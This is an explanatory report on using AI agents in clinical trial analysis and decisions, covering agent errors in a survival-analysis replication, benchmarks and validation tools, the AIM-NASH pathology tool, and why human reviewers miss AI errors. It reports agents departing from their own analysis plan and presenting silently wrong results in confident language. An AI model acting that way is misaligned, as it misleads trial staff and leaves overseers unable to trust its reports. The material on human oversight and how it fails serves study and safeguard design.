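The reference analysis has weaknesses of its own. Wu and colleagues found that several of its important variables violate the proportional hazards assumption. An agent that noticed this and changed the model would have moved away from the reference, and might have scored worse even though its statistics were better. Wu and colleagues also point out that the original code ignores clustering by patient. Two eyes of the same person tend to resemble each other, and treating them as unrelated overstates the model's precision. This criticism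 may not matter much, because the dataset probably has one eye per patient. Its public record, *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (2020), describes 7,802 first-treated eyes, and Fu and colleagues count 7,802 patients.

The agreement on median times is also limited reassurance, because the runs agreed on a figure that differs from the published one. They gave a median of 0.54 years for the time an eye stayed at 70 letters or better, while the published median is 1.1 years. The runs may have defined the end of that period differently from the paper.

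In some places the text of the article does not match its tables. Wu and colleagues write that all completed runs with the detailed plan had the reference number of eyes, but their table gives 5,809 for one of them. They mention the loss of 184 eyes only for Chat and Code, but the table shows it in a Cowork run too. They also report that the agent completed a diagnostic check in 17 of 18 runs, but they describe it as a check for overlapping variables in the results section and as a test of proportional hazards in the discussion.

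The most important contradiction concerns the number of injections. According to the text, the detailed plan excluded this variable, but according to a note under the table, it was required and the agent failed to enter it as a time-varying variable. The programmer should delete it if the text is right, but keep it and update it at each visit if the note is right. The original study reported a hazard ratio of 1.123 for the number of injections, so at least one of its models must have included it. The Cowork run with a hazard ratio of 1.329 is the clearest case because the agent broke its own plan, whichever model was right.

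### Other tests on clinical data

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinLens*, tested many more systems, including a stronger model. They built 126 tasks from public hospital records, with doctors' notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasound scans. In one task, the agent has to predict whether patients will deteriorate, using only what was known in the first 24 hours after admission. The agent submits its answer with intermediate files, such as the list of patients it included, so the researchers could check the answer and the steps behind it separately.

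The best system was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol working in Codex, a programming tool. It completed 86.4% of the tasks and gave the right answer in 54.0%, but passed every check in only 29.4%. No other system passed every check in more than 8% of the tasks. In a closer analysis of ten weaker systems, only 83 of 194 correct answers came from a valid analysis. In about half of the other 111, the agent's first error was linking a record to the wrong hospital stay or examination.

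An answer can be right despite such a mistake, either by luck or because the mistake doesn't affect it. As a control, the researchers had models guess without the data, and one guessed correctly in 18.8% of the tasks about hospital admissions. The researchers chose tasks that had proved difficult, so the scores don't show how often an agent would fail at an ordinary analysis. The gap between correct answers and valid analyses is more informative, and the best system had it too.

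Few benchmarks cover the statistics that trials depend on. *StatABench* (2026) argues that most benchmarks for data science agents measure general skills rather than rigorous statistical method, and it includes 20 tasks on survival analysis. *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, has a separate category for cases where an agent uses the required method with the wrong filters or settings. Most of the Moorfields errors would fit this category.

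### An order for checking

The errors suggest an order for the checks. The first is whether the analysis includes the right participants, because if it doesn't, every later number is wrong.

1. Count the participants. The agent should report how many people it started with, how many it removed at each step and why. Someone else then derives the final number from the original data. In the Moorfields study, 5,794 would not have matched 5,978.
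2. Look at the boundaries. For each rule with a threshold, list the people who fall exactly on it and see whether they are in or out. In the anticoagulant trial, these are the participants who missed exactly 20% of their doses. This takes a few minutes, and it is easier if the plan gives every threshold as "at least" or "more than".
3. Compare the model formula with the plan, one variable at a time. The reviewer should look for variables that the plan leaves out as well as those it includes, and check the units. She should read the code itself, since the agent's description of it may repeat the plan.
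4. Count the rows. If the program splits each person's follow-up into intervals, the number of rows will grow, but the total follow-up time and the number of events should stay the same. The run with 83,088 rows could have been caught at this point.
5. Test the assumptions. The plan should name the tests and state what to do if one fails, because the agent may not run them unasked. The reviewer should also ask how many analyses the agent tried.
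6. Check the direction of each effect. A physician can write down before seeing the results which way she expects each one to go. A surprising result may be real, so it is a reason to reread the code and not to change the finding.
7. Trace the text to the log. Every number in the report should appear in the log of the final program, and the team should keep that version of the program. The reviewer should also ask whether any earlier run failed.

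The number of analyses matters in the fifth check because the more tests an agent runs, the more are likely to look significant by chance. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), an expert reviewer criticised an agent for running 159 tests at the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the effects were real, one would expect about eight significant results.

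Wu and colleagues recommend explaining in the plan why a variable should stay out of the model. This is sensible, but they report that the detailed plan already did so and the agent included the variable anyway. The explanation may help a human reviewer more than it helps the agent. Vague wording is a different problem, because no reviewer can tell whether a program complies with it. For example, the agent wrote in one of its own plans that the number of injections "may be used".

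Wu and colleagues think this checking takes up much of the time the agent saves, although they did not measure it. They expect agents to benefit mainly experienced analysts, who can audit code quickly, and to be most dangerous for beginners, who can't.

Software can do some of the checking. *ProCARE* (2026), a system for studies based on hospital records, accepts a claim into the report only if it links to the supporting evidence. On 36 liver cancer tasks, this requirement and the system's other controls made claims easier to trace than with ordinary agents. The system would help with the seventh check.

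*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) presents PROVE, a system that looks for contradictions in a trial's tables. A language model identifies what each row and column means, and conventional programs then do the arithmetic, such as recalculating percentages and comparing the number of participants across tables. Lu, Zheng and Han, who work at the drug companies Daiichi-Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, tested PROVE on ten invented cancer trials with 15 planted errors each.

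When the tables used the expected labels, PROVE found every error, with or without the language model. When the researchers reworded the labels, it found 99.3% with the language model, compared with 58.8% for the best version without it. Seven biostatisticians who each reviewed one of the trials did worse than the automated versions, and their results varied more. But they had an hour at most, and the planted errors all belonged to types that PROVE was built to find. PROVE would probably miss an error like the loss of 184 eyes in the Moorfields study, because the tables would agree with each other if they were all based on 5,794 eyes.

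### Why a second run is not double programming

In the Moorfields experiment, the researchers could look up the right answer, but a trial has no published answer to compare with. Sponsors therefore often use double programming, in which two programmers work from the same plan without seeing each other's code and then compare their results. Lu and colleagues consider independent programming an essential form of quality control, but note that errors still reach the documents companies prepare for FDA's advisory committees.

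Comparing an agent's result with a second one can reveal errors that reading the code does not. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, describes three runs by GPT-5.6 Sol in which the procedure looked sound but the result was badly wrong. In one, the agent counted 266 cell nuclei where the reference had 2,062, and it ranked the experimental groups in the wrong order, which reversed the biological conclusion. In all three runs, only comparing the output files with the reference exposed the error.

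Double programming works because two people rarely make the same mistake. Running an agent again is the easiest way to get a second result, but the agent may repeat its mistake. Suppose a programmer has a 5% chance of getting a certain threshold wrong. If two programmers make mistakes independently, both get it wrong in 0.25% of cases. If an agent with the same error rate writes both programs and does the same thing each time, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and their results match perfectly. An agent repeated its mistake in this way in the Moorfields study, where all six Chat and Code runs given only the aims left out the same 184 eyes.

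Disagreement between repeat runs is still a useful warning. With the detailed plan, the three Chat runs gave hazard ratios of 1.260, 1.219 and 1.430, and anyone who compared them would have known that something was wrong. But repeat runs do little to reveal errors that the agent makes every time.

A sponsor can instead let the agent write one program and have a person write the other from the plan, without seeing the agent's code or results. This keeps the independence the method needs and still saves one of the two programming jobs. A second agent based on another company's model might also make different mistakes from the first, but the sponsor would have to test this. Even two people can make the same error if the plan is ambiguous, which is another reason to state every threshold exactly.

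The two programmers should compare their lists of participants first and their estimates second. In five of the Moorfields runs, the hazard ratio and the concordance matched the reference although 184 eyes were missing, so comparing only the final results would not have revealed the omission in any of the five.

AI may be more useful as an additional reviewer than as the second programmer. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI agents reviewed statistical projects that people had already reviewed. The agents found several problems that the human reviewers had not raised. The most serious involved code that ran without error but calculated the wrong quantity. However, the agents raised few of the human reviewers' points, so they would add to a human review but could not replace it.

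Researchers can also give the agent less to program. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether two versions of a drug are bioequivalent, meaning roughly that the body absorbs them in the same way. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as in the Moorfields experiment, but fixed tools prepare the data, fit the statistical model and calculate the result. The agent reached the same decisions as a validated statistical rule in the test cases, many of which the researchers chose because they were close to the line between bioequivalent and not.

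Fixed tools are also much cheaper to test. The researchers could examine how rounding affects the rule's error rate on 500,000 simulated studies in each of 936 scenarios. A session with the full agent costs about $1.50, so running it on every study in just one scenario would cost about $750,000. A sponsor that analyses many similar trials could therefore validate a set of standard programs thoroughly and let the agent choose among them. The statistician would still have to check that the agent chose the right program and ran it on the right participants.

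## Medical decisions in a trial: eligibility, side effects and endpoints

Medical decisions in a trial are often harder to undo than a faulty analysis program, which the sponsor can correct and run again. Five of them affect a participant directly or shape the main result: whether a patient is eligible, whether the drug caused a side effect, whether an endpoint occurred, whether a participant leaves the trial, and whether to change the protocol. An endpoint is an outcome that the trial uses to compare the treatments, such as a stroke or a major bleed.

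An agent can gather the evidence for all five decisions. The table shows who makes each one and what that person should look at first. The legal deadlines come from the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation. US rules also give sponsors 7 or 15 days for urgent safety reports.

| Decision | Who decides | Deadline | What an agent may prepare | What to look at before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient is eligible | Investigator or another physician on the site's team | Before random assignment | Each criterion with the value or passage that supports it | Original laboratory reports and their dates, all unclear criteria, and the patient's own answers |
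| The drug caused a serious side effect | Investigator, and separately the sponsor | Investigator tells the sponsor about the event within 24 hours, and the sponsor has 7 or 15 days to report certain events to regulators | A timeline of doses, symptoms, tests and other drugs | Dates in the original record, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug |
| An endpoint occurred | Often a committee of physicians who do not know the treatment | Before the sponsor closes the database for analysis | A file of the relevant records without the treatment | Source documents and the protocol's definition |
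| A participant leaves | Participant, or the investigator for medical reasons | Immediately if the participant asks or is in danger | A summary of the reasons and of the follow-up still possible | What the participant actually said |
| The protocol changes | Sponsor, with approval from the ethics committee and often the regulator | Before the change takes effect, except for urgent safety measures | A draft and a list of the documents it affects | Effects on participants' risk, on consent and on the analysis |

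### Confirming eligibility

An investigator who checks the platelet count the agent reported against the laboratory report should also check the date and the patient's name. She can't check every line of a long protocol this carefully, so it makes sense to check the original source for each criterion that protects the patient, such as platelets, kidney function, pregnancy and other medication, and for a sample of the rest.

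It is harder to confirm that no exclusion applies, because the evidence is often that the agent found nothing. If the protocol excludes anyone who has had a brain haemorrhage, an agent that finds no mention of one will probably report that the patient qualifies. But another hospital may have recorded one. The investigator has to ask the patient, and the agent can help by separately listing the criteria it marked as met only because the record doesn't mention a problem.

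### Judging whether the drug caused a side effect

A side effect is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens her life, puts her in hospital or leaves a lasting disability. The sponsor must send regulators an urgent report if a serious event is also unexpected and someone suspects the drug caused it. The deadline is 7 days after the sponsor learns of the event if it was fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise. In an anticoagulant trial, a stomach bleed may not require an urgent report because it is a known effect of these drugs, but sudden liver failure probably would.

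Under the EU rules, either the investigator's or the sponsor's suspicion that the drug caused the event can trigger the report, and the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's judgement. It is therefore more dangerous for the investigator to wrongly judge an event unrelated to the drug than to wrongly judge it related, because only the sponsor's assessment can then trigger the report. If both rely on agents built on the same language model, the second assessment may repeat the first one's mistake.

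Detecting a side effect is easier than deciding what caused it. An abstract from the World Medical Innovation Forum (2025) describes a system in which several language models work together to detect side effects in doctors' notes, grade them and identify their cause. Measured against expert oncologists, the system detected side effects with 98% accuracy, while research coordinators reached 66%. These figures don't cover decisions about cause, the part the investigator has to sign.

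Omnicuris (2026) summarises a study in which language models judged how likely it was that a drug had caused a side effect, using the World Health Organization's causality categories, which range from "certain" to "unlikely". The best combination of model and prompt, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.641. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's score was fairly close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.762. Its highest accuracy was 80.4%.

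The cases in that study were easier than those in a trial, because the researchers had already organised the timing, the effect of stopping the drug and the alternative causes into a standard format. An agent in a trial would first have to find all this in the hospital record. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, lightweight model, and current models may do better.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show the direction of a model's errors. Calling an unrelated event "possible" causes an unnecessary report, but calling a related event "unlikely" may prevent a necessary one. A sponsor testing an agent should count errors that could prevent a necessary report separately. The investigator should write down her own view of the cause before she reads the agent's.

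### Deciding whether an endpoint occurred

Physicians at different hospitals apply different standards when deciding whether an event was a heart attack. Many large trials therefore have a clinical events committee decide whether suspected endpoints count, even if the site's physician has already made a diagnosis. This is called adjudication. *The GUIDE-HF protocol*, for a heart failure trial, is typical. An independent committee compares each suspected event with definitions fixed in advance, without knowing which treatment the patient received, and a third adjudicator can settle disagreements. If a patient was treated elsewhere, staff ask the family for discharge summaries, medication records and test results.

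An agent can assemble these files, but it must preserve the blinding. If the existing drug in the anticoagulant trial is warfarin, regular results from a particular clotting test may reveal who takes it. The agent should not have access to the treatment codes, and a person outside the committee should check its files for clues like this.

Researchers have also tested language models on making the decision itself. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) used records from trials by the drug company Eli Lilly. One step extracted the relevant events from the records, and GPT-4 then assessed the possible causes of death using the committee's guidelines. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on whether a death was cardiovascular in 68% of cases. The extraction step had missed 29% of the relevant events, so GPT-4 often worked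 from incomplete evidence.

The researchers had another language model grade the reasoning for 100 patients. It rated 98% of the explanations as logically consistent and 96% as faithful to the guidelines, but only 31% as correct about the relevant time frames. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a model's grades are uncertain. Still, a committee member who reads only the explanation would find it coherent and might not notice that a heart attack in it happened two years before the trial. Dates are therefore among the first things to compare with the source.

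*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on a simpler task. The researchers trained a small model to read 1,046 transcribed follow-up calls from a heart trial in China and answer questions such as whether the participant had died or gone to hospital. At one hospital, the model agreed with the reference answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% for four staff members. But the staff had each done only about 30 such interviews. The model had also learned from answers by the same experienced interviewers who set the reference answers, which probably gave it an advantage. Those interviewers had disagreed with each other on 8.1% of the answers before a panel settled them.

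The trial's events committee had access to medical records as well as the calls. The model agreed with the committee almost perfectly on deaths, but in only 53.2% of cases on whether participants had undergone coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The reference answers based on the calls agreed with the committee only slightly more often, at 56.4%. Interviewers asked about "surgery" because participants might not know the medical term, and in 31% of the calls the subject never came up. A model can therefore closely match human readers of a call and still be wrong about what happened to the patient.

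More recent systems send difficult cases to people. The American Society of Nephrology's *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication* summarises a talk about an AI system that agreed with the committee of the DELIVER heart failure trial in 83% of cases overall and 96% of those where it was confident. The committee could then concentrate on the cases where the AI was not confident. It is hard to tell how much of the 4% disagreement in the confident cases is AI error without knowing how often a second committee would have agreed with the first. A sponsor could find out by having a second group of physicians adjudicate a sample of those cases without seeing the AI's or the committee's answers.

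Other studies compare the final estimate rather than each decision. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reports that a model based on Claude estimated nearly the same progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) as trained people did in 14 types of cancer. This is encouraging for research on existing records, but an average can be right even when many individual dates are wrong, if the errors cancel out.

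Errors that affect both groups equally can still distort a comparison of two treatments. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 40 on the existing anticoagulant and 20 on the new one have a major bleed. If an agent adds 20 false bleeds to each group, the totals become 60 and 40, and the existing drug appears to cause 1.5 times as many bleeds instead of twice as many. Random errors tend to make two drugs look more alike, which can favour the sponsor in the many trials that aim to show a new drug is no worse than an existing one.

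### AIM-NASH and the pathologist's signature

AIM-NASH, a tool that reads liver biopsies, provides the clearest test of what a human signature adds. Its scores can determine both who enters a trial and whether the drug is judged to have worked. It analyses images in a fixed way and doesn't plan or search, so it isn't an agent, but regulators have examined it more closely than any agent.

The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), formerly called NASH, in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring (fibrosis). A pathologist scores a biopsy for fat, inflammation, ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) and fibrosis. To enter a trial, patients typically need a combined score of at least 4 for the first three, plus a certain stage of fibrosis. After treatment, a patient may count as a success if fibrosis has improved by at least one stage.

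Pathologists often disagree about these scores, so trials commonly use two readers and a third to break ties. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows a single pathologist using AIM-NASH to replace this panel. The US regulator also qualified the tool in December 2025, and FDA (2025) describes it as the first AI drug development tool the agency has qualified. Sponsors may use a qualified tool for its stated purpose in any suitable trial. PathAI (2025), which makes AIM-NASH, now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist.

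The main validation study covered 1,501 cases from three drug trials. The table gives agreement with an expert panel as a weighted kappa, which counts small errors less than large ones. The first column of results comes from a separate study of 607 samples.

| Feature and scale | Two pathologists give the same score | One pathologist and the panel | Pathologist with AIM-NASH and the panel | AIM-NASH alone and the panel |
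|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat (0–3) | 70.3% | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation (0–3) | 45.3% | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning (0–2) | 55.6% | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis (0–4) | 61.5% | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Pathologists using the tool agreed more closely with the panel on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most. They did about as well with the tool as without it on fat and fibrosis. The tool gave the same score in 93% to 96% of cases when the same laboratory scanned a slide on three different days, and in 85% to 91% when three laboratories scanned it.

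The last two columns are nearly identical. Adding the pathologist to the tool improved agreement by 0.017 for fibrosis and by 0.003 or less for everything else.

The pathologist looks at the slide and the tool's scores and accepts or rejects each score. If her score differs from the tool's by one point, she has to accept the tool's. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the scores differ by two points or more. In the validation study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%.

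A one-point difference in a score can decide whether a patient qualifies for the trial or whether the treatment counts as having worked. Suppose the tool scores a patient's fibrosis as stage 3 before treatment and stage 2 afterwards, while the pathologist would have scored it as stage 3 both times. If she signs both of the tool's scores, the patient counts as a success.

EMA's argument for the rule, that it reduces individual bias and inconsistency, is a good one. Two pathologists give the same fibrosis stage only about 62% of the time, so letting each adjust the score by a point would bring back much of the variation that the tool removes. But FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes them sign scores they would not have given.

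The workflow therefore makes the pathologist's review close to a formality for small differences in the score. Confidence in these scores rests on the validation study, much as an investigator trusts a platelet count because the laboratory's method has been validated. The pathologist can't correct a systematic bias in the tool if it usually amounts to one stage. The tool may have such a bias. Compared with pathologists working alone, the assisted readings identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel placed at fibrosis stage 2 or 3, but correctly ruled out 8.6 points fewer of the others. Many trials recruit patients at these stages, so some patients who don't qualify could be enrolled.

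The pathologist's review is a real check on whether the tool should score the slide at all. She has to confirm that the sample and stain are good enough and look for signs of another disease. PathAI acknowledged that it had not trained the tool on tissue from other organs or on unfamiliar artefacts. EMA considered this a minor problem because a pathologist always takes part. The kappas in the table don't measure how well pathologists identify slides the tool shouldn't score, since they only cover slides that received a score.

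The choice of reader can also change a trial's result. In an earlier trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the benefit was not statistically significant with the original pathologist's scores, but it became significant when researchers rescored the trial with the tool alone. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective with the tool. EMA saw changes in both directions and no sign of systematic bias. A sponsor should still choose the reader before anyone sees the results. EMA advises sponsors to test whether the drug's effect differs between the tool's scores and human scores for the rejected slides.

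EMA's opinion applies only to the current, locked version of the tool, and a major change may require a new qualification. Sponsors can't expect the same stability from an agent that runs on a commercial language model. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task at three different times, its agreement with the reference was 87.5%, 83.4% and 87.3%.

### Which actions should wait for a person

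*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that three kinds of action always require documented human authorisation before an agent carries them out: changing the protocol or the statistical analysis plan, withdrawing a participant after the agent reports a safety problem or finds that the participant no longer qualifies, and safety escalation, which includes classifying and reporting serious adverse events. In each case, the agent proposes the action, the investigator or a delegate reviews the evidence and approves or overrides the proposal, and the system records who decided, when and why.

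They wrote the proposal for trials of medical devices in Taiwan and have not tested it. One case they cite in support is that of Pieces Technologies, which settled with the Texas attorney general after an investigation found that its advertised error rates for AI-written clinical summaries were probably inaccurate. The case is a good reason to distrust a vendor's figures, but it doesn't show that a signature prevents harm.

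Requiring a physician's signature before a protocol change goes to the ethics committee adds hardly any time, because the committee normally has to approve the change anyway. Suppose an agent finds that the minimum platelet count excludes many candidates and drafts an amendment that lowers it from 75 to 50 billion per litre. Even if the draft is well written and its estimate of the effect on recruitment is correct, a physician has to decide whether the additional risk of bleeding is acceptable. If participants are in immediate danger, the sponsor and investigator can act first and seek approval afterwards.

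Withdrawal should need an investigator's authorisation only when the agent proposes it. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason, and their request should not have to wait for anyone's approval. But if a participant says on the phone that she doesn't want to take the tablets any more, an agent might record that she has left the trial. She may still be willing to come to visits, and if the staff stop contacting her, they won't learn about it if she has a stroke two months later. The investigator should read or listen to what she said, and ask her what she meant if it is unclear.

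Safety escalation is the difficult case because waiting can cause harm. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, which summarises a January 2026 meeting of researchers, regulators and companies, concludes that people cannot review every AI output at scale. It notes that wearable sensors will produce more data than people can read, and that a first pass by AI could identify safety signals early. Much of that benefit would be lost if every signal had to wait for a person's approval.

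Suppose an agent reads laboratory results at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and finds that a participant's haemoglobin has dropped from 13 to 8 grams per decilitre, which suggests a major bleed. If the agent needs authorisation to escalate and the coordinator is away until 9 a.m. on Monday, the escalation is delayed by 55 hours. The participant could die in that time, yet the investigator might still meet her 24-hour legal deadline, because it starts when she learns of the event.

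The two positions are compatible if the rule separates raising an alarm from deciding what to do about it. The agent should call the physician on duty immediately, without asking anyone. The physician then decides whether to stop the drug, whether it caused the bleed and whether to report it. The alarm should stay open until a person authorises closing it. Lee and colleagues' term "safety escalation" could cover both raising the alarm and deciding how to respond, so a sponsor that adopts their proposal should specify which one the term means.

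Too many alarms can also be a problem, because physicians who are woken unnecessarily may start to ignore the calls. To limit this, the investigator and the sponsor's safety physician can agree in advance on a short list of findings that justify a call at night, such as a large drop in haemoglobin. Other findings can wait until morning.

The same urgency doesn't justify letting the agent send the report to the regulator by itself. The report includes a judgement about the cause, and in a blinded trial the sponsor usually has to find out which drug the participant received before sending it. Seven days is enough time for a physician to do this properly if the alarm reached someone on the first night. If the physician on duty doesn't answer, the agent should call the next person on the list.

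## Why human reviewers miss errors

A pathologist who uses AIM-NASH has to accept a score that differs from her own by one point. Most reviewers in a trial are free to reject an agent's output, but in experiments people still approve many wrong outputs. Psychologists described several of the reasons decades before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how engineers in industrial plants and aviation automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. It argues that the more advanced the system is, the more may depend on an operator who is badly placed to help.

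Reviewers miss errors partly because their attention lapses. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked well for a long time. Managers tried to keep them alert by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An investigator can likewise sign an eligibility form without noticing what it says.

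Another problem is that companies install a computer because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. The computer may process more factors, and process them faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

This applies only partly to trials. A plant operator has to keep up with the process, while an investigator can stop and check the platelet count against the laboratory report. When she has no such source to check, as in judging whether the drug caused a bleed, her position is closer to the operator's. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports on a 2026 study in *Science* in which a language model did better than physicians at broadly similar tasks. A physician who reviews such a model's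 work may be checking reasoning that is better than her own.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the machine's advice and counting how many people follow the wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

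Physicians offered unchanged ChatGPT advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the second group's six cases came with correct advice, so if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

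No group in this trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that helps to separate the two. Correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was with no advice.

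Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

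Less experienced people may also gain the most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. A sponsor that lets junior staff review an agent's work because the agent is good should expect the quality of their reviews to depend on whether the agent is right.

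*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a system's recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong ones. It also reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to check.

### When errors are rare

In these experiments, a large share of the advice contained planted errors. A useful agent makes far fewer errors. If an agent copies one platelet count in 200 incorrectly, the person checking the counts sees on average 199 correct ones for every wrong one, and it is natural to start skimming.

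Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped after seeing that it did a good job. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake, which is sensible. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

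The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, typically because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them. In the anticoagulant trial, for example, checking that the program runs and fills every table would not reveal a wrong threshold for missed doses.

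Bainbridge's argument and the interviews both suggest that attention declines as errors become rarer, but neither part of the study measured how quickly it declines.

### More output than anyone can read

An agent that checks 400 patients against 25 eligibility criteria makes 10,000 judgements. A coordinator who spent 20 seconds reviewing each one would need about 56 hours. If she has one afternoon, she will check only a small fraction of them, whatever the procedure requires.

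AI can also create unnecessary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that had AI draft a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff did not answer. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and the unwanted ones gave them more to review.

How many errors a reviewer finds depends heavily on how often she checks the source. *Counting the Bandages* includes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short financial reports, each with twelve figures, against the original statements. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment did not test people, who also get tired. But a person who reads only the draft has the same basic problem, because a wrong number can look as plausible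 as the right one.

Frequent requests for approval make reviewers more likely to miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to them. A sponsor that adds a sign-off to every step may therefore get less scrutiny of the steps that matter.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much reviewing it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

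### Fluent text

Reviewers also judge a text by how it sounds. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that this works reasonably well between people, because a confident speaker risks her reputation if she is wrong. Developers train language models to write what readers prefer, so the models produce the same confident style without that risk. A coordinator who is unsure of a platelet count might write "probably 75, hard to read", which prompts the investigator to check it, whereas an agent may write "75, criterion met".

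PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 missed each faulty draft. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

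Correcting an AI draft may also take longer than writing one from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which draws on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians. The study's co-leader, Sarah Preum, says that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". A busy physician who knows that a proper correction will take longer than starting again has a reason not to check the draft closely.

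It is still unclear how much of the problem comes from fluency. Biro and colleagues did not compare polished drafts with clumsy ones, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent text increases automation bias. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions that consisted only of a category, so automation bias can occur without fluent text, though fluency may add to it.

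### Errors in steps the reviewer never sees

An agent's output can be wrong because of a step that the reviewer never looked at. If an agent takes n steps and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. For 20 steps:

- at 99% per step, 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, so 82% of runs are free of errors;
- at 95% per step, 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so only 36% are.

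This calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way and that errors are independent, which they usually aren't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes three problems: contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a wrong result; drift, in which it moves away from its goal or plan; and cascades, in which one error influences several later steps. Dependence between errors does not necessarily make error-free runs rarer. If each step is right 99% of the time when every earlier step was right, 82% of 20-step runs are error-free, however badly errors spread in the rest. But the other 18% may contain many errors instead of one.

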